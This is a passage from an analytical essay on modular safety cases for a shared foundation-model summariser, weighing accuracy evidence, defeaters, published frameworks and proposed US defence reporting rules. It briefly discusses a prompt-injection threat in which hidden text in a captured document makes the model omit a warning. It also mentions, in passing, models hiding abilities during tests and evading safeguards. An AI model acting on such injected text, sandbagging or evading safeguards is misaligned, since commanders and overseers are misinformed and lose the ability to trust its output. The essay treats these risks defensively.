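The method saves the most work on the accuracy check, but it can also go wrong there. Suppose the unit grades summaries of 300 English intercepts and 300 Arabic documents, and finds no mistakes in the English set and six in the Arabic set. The Arabic error rate is 2%, which is 20 times the core's limit, so the core is void for Arabic. This would not be surprising, since Khlaaf and Myers West cite evidence that foundation models have been much less accurate in languages other than English, particularly Arabic.

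The error-free result on 300 English intercepts is not enough by itself to show that the model meets the limit. If its error rate on English intercepts were 0.5%, five times the limit, it would still have a 22% chance of summarising all 300 without a mistake. The unit therefore also relies on the agency's 3,000 summaries, but it can do so only if it can explain why an intercept should be about as easy to summarise as a hospital report.

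Other programs also transcribe and translate the intercepts before the summariser receives them. If speech recognition gets 98% of them right and translation 97%, about 5% will contain an error before the summariser starts, and even a perfect summary will repeat it. Khlaaf and Myers West warn about such accumulated errors, and mention faulty transcription and translation of intercepted communications by Israeli forces in Gaza. The core can be entirely correct about the summariser and still not cover these errors.

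Even if the whole table had carried over, the unit would have evidence for a rate of one in 10,000, which is ten times its limit of one in 100,000. It could try to close the gap with a second program that compares the names, places and dates in each summary with the original. That program would have to catch at least nine in ten of the errors the analysts miss, which are probably hard to catch.

### Defeaters and review triggers

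A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false. The writer of a safety case lists defeaters beside each claim, then either answers them with evidence or records them as open. The practice exists because people who write safety cases usually want the system approved and tend to collect evidence that supports approval, as the Nimrod's assessors did. Khlaaf and Myers West, who object to much of what AI developers call a safety case, consider defeaters an established way to counter this bias.

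The best defeaters are specific enough that somebody could go and look. "The model might be unreliable" gives a tester nothing to do. These are some for the intelligence unit, each with an event that should reopen the question later:

| Reason the claim might be false | Possible answer | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The graders overlooked mistakes too | Plant mistakes among the graded summaries and count how many they find | An analyst reports a mistake that the graders had passed |
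| The unit's reports differ from those in the tests | Test on a random sample from the unit's archive | A new source or language exceeds 1% of the reports |
| Busy analysts stop opening the originals | Plant errors in daily work | Analysts miss more than one planted error in ten |
| Hidden text in a document makes the model leave out a warning | Let skilled attackers try, and compare each summary with the original by other means | Someone publishes an attack that works on the public version |

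The defeater in the last row can't be fully answered, because failed attacks in a test don't prove that every attack would fail. It therefore stays open, and Feakins and colleagues say it is the job of the "risk owner", or duty holder, to either accept the remaining risk or pay for more safeguards. In a modular case, that person needs to see the open defeaters from every module. A developer that sent the unit only its claims and test scores would leave out what the risk owner most needs.

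A trigger should be an event or a number. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a draft for the 2027 defence act, would set up a Pentagon programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, "vulnerability" would include any exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect a mission's performance or create safety risks. That broad definition is sensible for a law, but the unit would still need its own numbers, because an analyst can't tell on a given day whether a systemic issue has begun.

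### What the published frameworks offer

The BIG argument of Habli and colleagues comes closest to the structure used here. It has separate modules for ethics, the system in its setting, purpose-specific models and general-purpose models. The summariser's core belongs in the general-purpose module. The software that finds documents for the model to read belongs in the purpose-specific module, and the analysts and their deadlines belong in the system module.

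The system module has to include an argument that the system stays safe outside its defined operating context as well as inside it. This matters to military users because their plans usually change soon. If the unit approves the summariser for English only and an Arabic document arrives, the software should pass the document to a linguist without summarising it, and somebody should have tested that it does.

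Habli and colleagues give a medical example of fixing a hazard by changing the model, which is rarely possible when the model is shared. Researchers had trained a model to recommend doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes of dose are dangerous, and the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers cut the figure to 8% by changing the model's inputs and penalising such jumps in training. An intelligence unit that finds a foundation model dropping the dates of old reports can rarely have it retrained, because the developer has many other customers, so the unit has to build a date check around the model. Habli and colleagues accept that designing frontier models for safety may be one of the hardest aims to achieve, and suggest designing the way people use them instead.

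The paper takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard but does not cover military uses of general models. The gap is widest in the ethics module, which includes the claim that no group bears only the risks of a system and gets none of the benefits. A family living near a missile launcher bears the risk of the enemy's targeting software and gets no benefit from it. No army could support that claim as written, so a military safety case would need a replacement based on the law of war.

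*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable templates and patterns. A template is a blueprint for a whole safety case with blanks to fill in, and a pattern is a piece of argument for a recurring difficulty. One of the four patterns is for tasks that have no reliable right answer. With this pattern, the writer of the safety case argues that the system adds no more risk than whatever it replaces, which may never have passed a formal assessment.

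The health agency could use this pattern by comparing the model with the junior staff who used to write its summaries. The intelligence unit could reuse the pattern but not the agency's finished argument, even if the model performed equally well there, because the unit's analysts may have been better or worse than the agency's juniors.

Lee and colleagues' case study is a civilian AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. It resembles intelligence work in that bidders also write documents to influence whoever reads them, but a losing bidder can usually appeal. The researchers also imagine a registry in which agencies store and share verified safety cases. The shared core could go into such a registry, but the unit's own part would be secret, so the health agency couldn't inspect its evidence and would gain nothing from it.

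Feakins and colleagues' critique poses the most difficulty for a shared core. They complain that safety cases for frontier AI consist mostly of arguments made at release that tests found nothing bad. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and crash-free flight tests are only one part of the argument. On this view, the unit should ask the developer about more than the test scores, including how it chose the training data and what it changed after early tests went badly.

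Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a safety case into pieces. Another research group had proposed a separate "pretraining safety case", and they reply that decisions at one stage affect the others, so separate pieces undermine the view of the whole. Habli co-wrote both this critique and the modular BIG argument, so the critique presumably doesn't reject modules as such, but it is a fair warning about modules that nobody connects. If the developer is responsible for the core, a contractor for the document search and an officer for the analysts, one person still has to be responsible for the summary that reaches the commander.

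On national security, Feakins and colleagues mostly raise doubts. They find a "national security safety case" surprising, because safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, especially in defence. That separation is hard to maintain for the summariser. Hidden text in a captured document is a security attack, but the resulting harm, a misinformed commander, is a safety failure. Habli and colleagues want the two fields to work more closely together, and for language models they seem to be right. The critique's worked example covers deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, but doesn't include a military user.

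None of the three publications shows that a modular safety case makes a foundation model safer. Habli and colleagues call for case studies on real AI systems, and note that critics say even traditional safety cases lack robust evidence that they work. Industries have adopted safety cases largely because they look sensible.

### Can a general core prove anything?

Khlaaf and Myers West would probably object to having a shared core at all. They argue that safety exists only for a stated use, and that assessing "general" safety would be intractable because nobody could list all the hazards. A core with no stated setting has no defined hazards, and more tests wouldn't change this, just as testing a braking chip for longer wouldn't show that a particular car can stop.

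They criticise the BIG argument on these grounds in a footnote. It refines general safety arguments, they allow, but it has no concrete risk thresholds and leaves the decision on tolerable risk to "AI advisors". They are right about the thresholds. The top claim of the general-purpose module is that the model's capabilities do not cause "unacceptable outcomes", and whoever fills in the template has to define the term. The point about advisors looks like a misreading. In the BIG argument, an AI advisor is one possible safeguard, which oversees the model, and the people affected or their representatives judge what is acceptable. (Whether one AI system should vouch for another is a separate worry, and a reasonable one.)

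The best reply is to stop claiming that the core shows safety. The core can still report findings that are true for every reader, such as "version 4.1 made no important mistake in 3,000 hospital summaries" and "version 4.1 can write working attack code". Habli and colleagues suggest something similar for behaviour that would be alarming anywhere, such as hiding an ability during tests. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model doesn't behave this way, without calling the result safe or unsafe, and to assess the risk once the setting is known. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be constructive if they borrow from systematic safety engineering, but they deny that such tests establish safety.

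The remaining disagreement is about labels, which matter here. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that safety terms can mislead duty holders into approving a system that only looks compliant. An officer who has 30 days to install a model and a document headed "safety case" may well conclude that the safety work has been done. Developers could easily avoid this by calling the core a record of model evidence and printing its assumptions on the first page.

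The reply works for limited claims, but those claims also rest on assumptions, and nobody can list all the assumptions for a foundation model. The supplier of a braking chip knows what the chip does and which signals it receives, but a summariser's accuracy may depend on the length of a report, the order of its paragraphs, or a template that only one army uses. Comparisons between models also depend on hidden conditions. Habli and colleagues show test results in which the image classifier that did best on clear pictures was no longer the best once haze thickened.

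People overlook assumptions even in simple software. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli program that used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians were in an area. It took no account of phones that were switched off or out of power, or of children who didn't have one. The assumption that phone signals show how many people are present is easy to see once it is written down. With a foundation model, there may be nothing comparable to write down, because the assumption came out of training and no engineer chose it.

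The more assumptions a core contains, the less likely it is that all of them will hold in a new setting. If the assumptions are independent and each is 99% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 82% for 20 assumptions and about 61% for 50. Narrowing the use helps because fewer conditions can then be violated. An example is a summariser that accepts only English reports of up to ten pages from four known sources.

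Testing on a random sample of the new user's real work also helps, because it tests assumptions that nobody thought to list as well as the listed ones. A sample of 300 reports has about a 95% chance of including an unnoticed feature that appears in one report in 100, but only a 3% chance of including one that appears in one report in 10,000. A modular safety case can therefore handle common differences between a health agency and an intelligence unit reasonably well, but for rare differences it offers little beyond the safeguards around the model.

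### Keeping the case current

When the developer releases version 4.2, the fingerprint no longer matches and every claim in the core is open to question again. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI system often doesn't control when this happens, because a supplier can change a model without notice. The intelligence unit runs the model on its own network, so the model stays the same until the unit replaces it, but the health agency's cloud service could switch to version 4.2 overnight.

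Retesting can reuse earlier results. Suppose the agency kept its 3,000 test reports and the graded summaries. It runs version 4.2 on the same reports, and a program finds that the two versions' summaries contain different facts in 120 cases. People then grade only those 120. If they find no mistakes, version 4.2 has none in the whole set, and the agency has the same support for the one-in-1,000 figure with a twenty-fifth of the grading. This works only if the program detects every difference that matters. The agency also has to keep the reports from the developer, since a model trained on them would do well on them but might be no better on anything else.

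The customer first has to know that something has changed. A bill from the US senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would give the Pentagon some of this information. As Vincent reported in October, it would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material. At least every 90 days, they would also have to certify that everything they had submitted was still accurate and complete.

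Each report could trigger a review of the summariser's safety case. If someone steals the weights of version 4.1, an opponent can practise on his own copy, so the unit should go back to its defeater about hidden text. After a report that the model has evaded a safeguard, the unit should reopen the claims that rely on that safeguard.

But the duties Vincent lists cover security, incidents and behaviour, not ordinary updates. If version 4.2 dropped dates from summaries more often than version 4.1 did and the developer didn't notice, it would have nothing to report. The 90-day certificate is also slow for a department that wants new models within 30 days of release. And the reports would go to the Pentagon, so the health agency wouldn't hear about faults in a model it also uses. A short notice with every new version would be more useful for a modular safety case than most of the bill. The notice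 could give the new fingerprint, what the developer changed, and which of the core's tests the developer has rerun.

The bill was still a proposal in October, and no later action on it appears to be public. If Congress passes it, the defence secretary will have 180 days to write the regulations, so contractors are unlikely to have to report anything before the middle of 2027. Part of it may instead become law through the annual defence act. In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes language in that act that would make AI contractors report possible insider threats, a narrower subject than a model's behaviour. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October.

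In June, Representative Jackson of Texas proposed a lighter approach in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The Pentagon would issue nonbinding guidance to contractors on insider threats, and contractors would not have to report anything.

The Pentagon may not need a new law to ask for notice of updates. The 2026 defence act requires it to produce an assessment framework, including testing procedures, by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The department could make notice of updates part of those procedures or write it into its next contracts.
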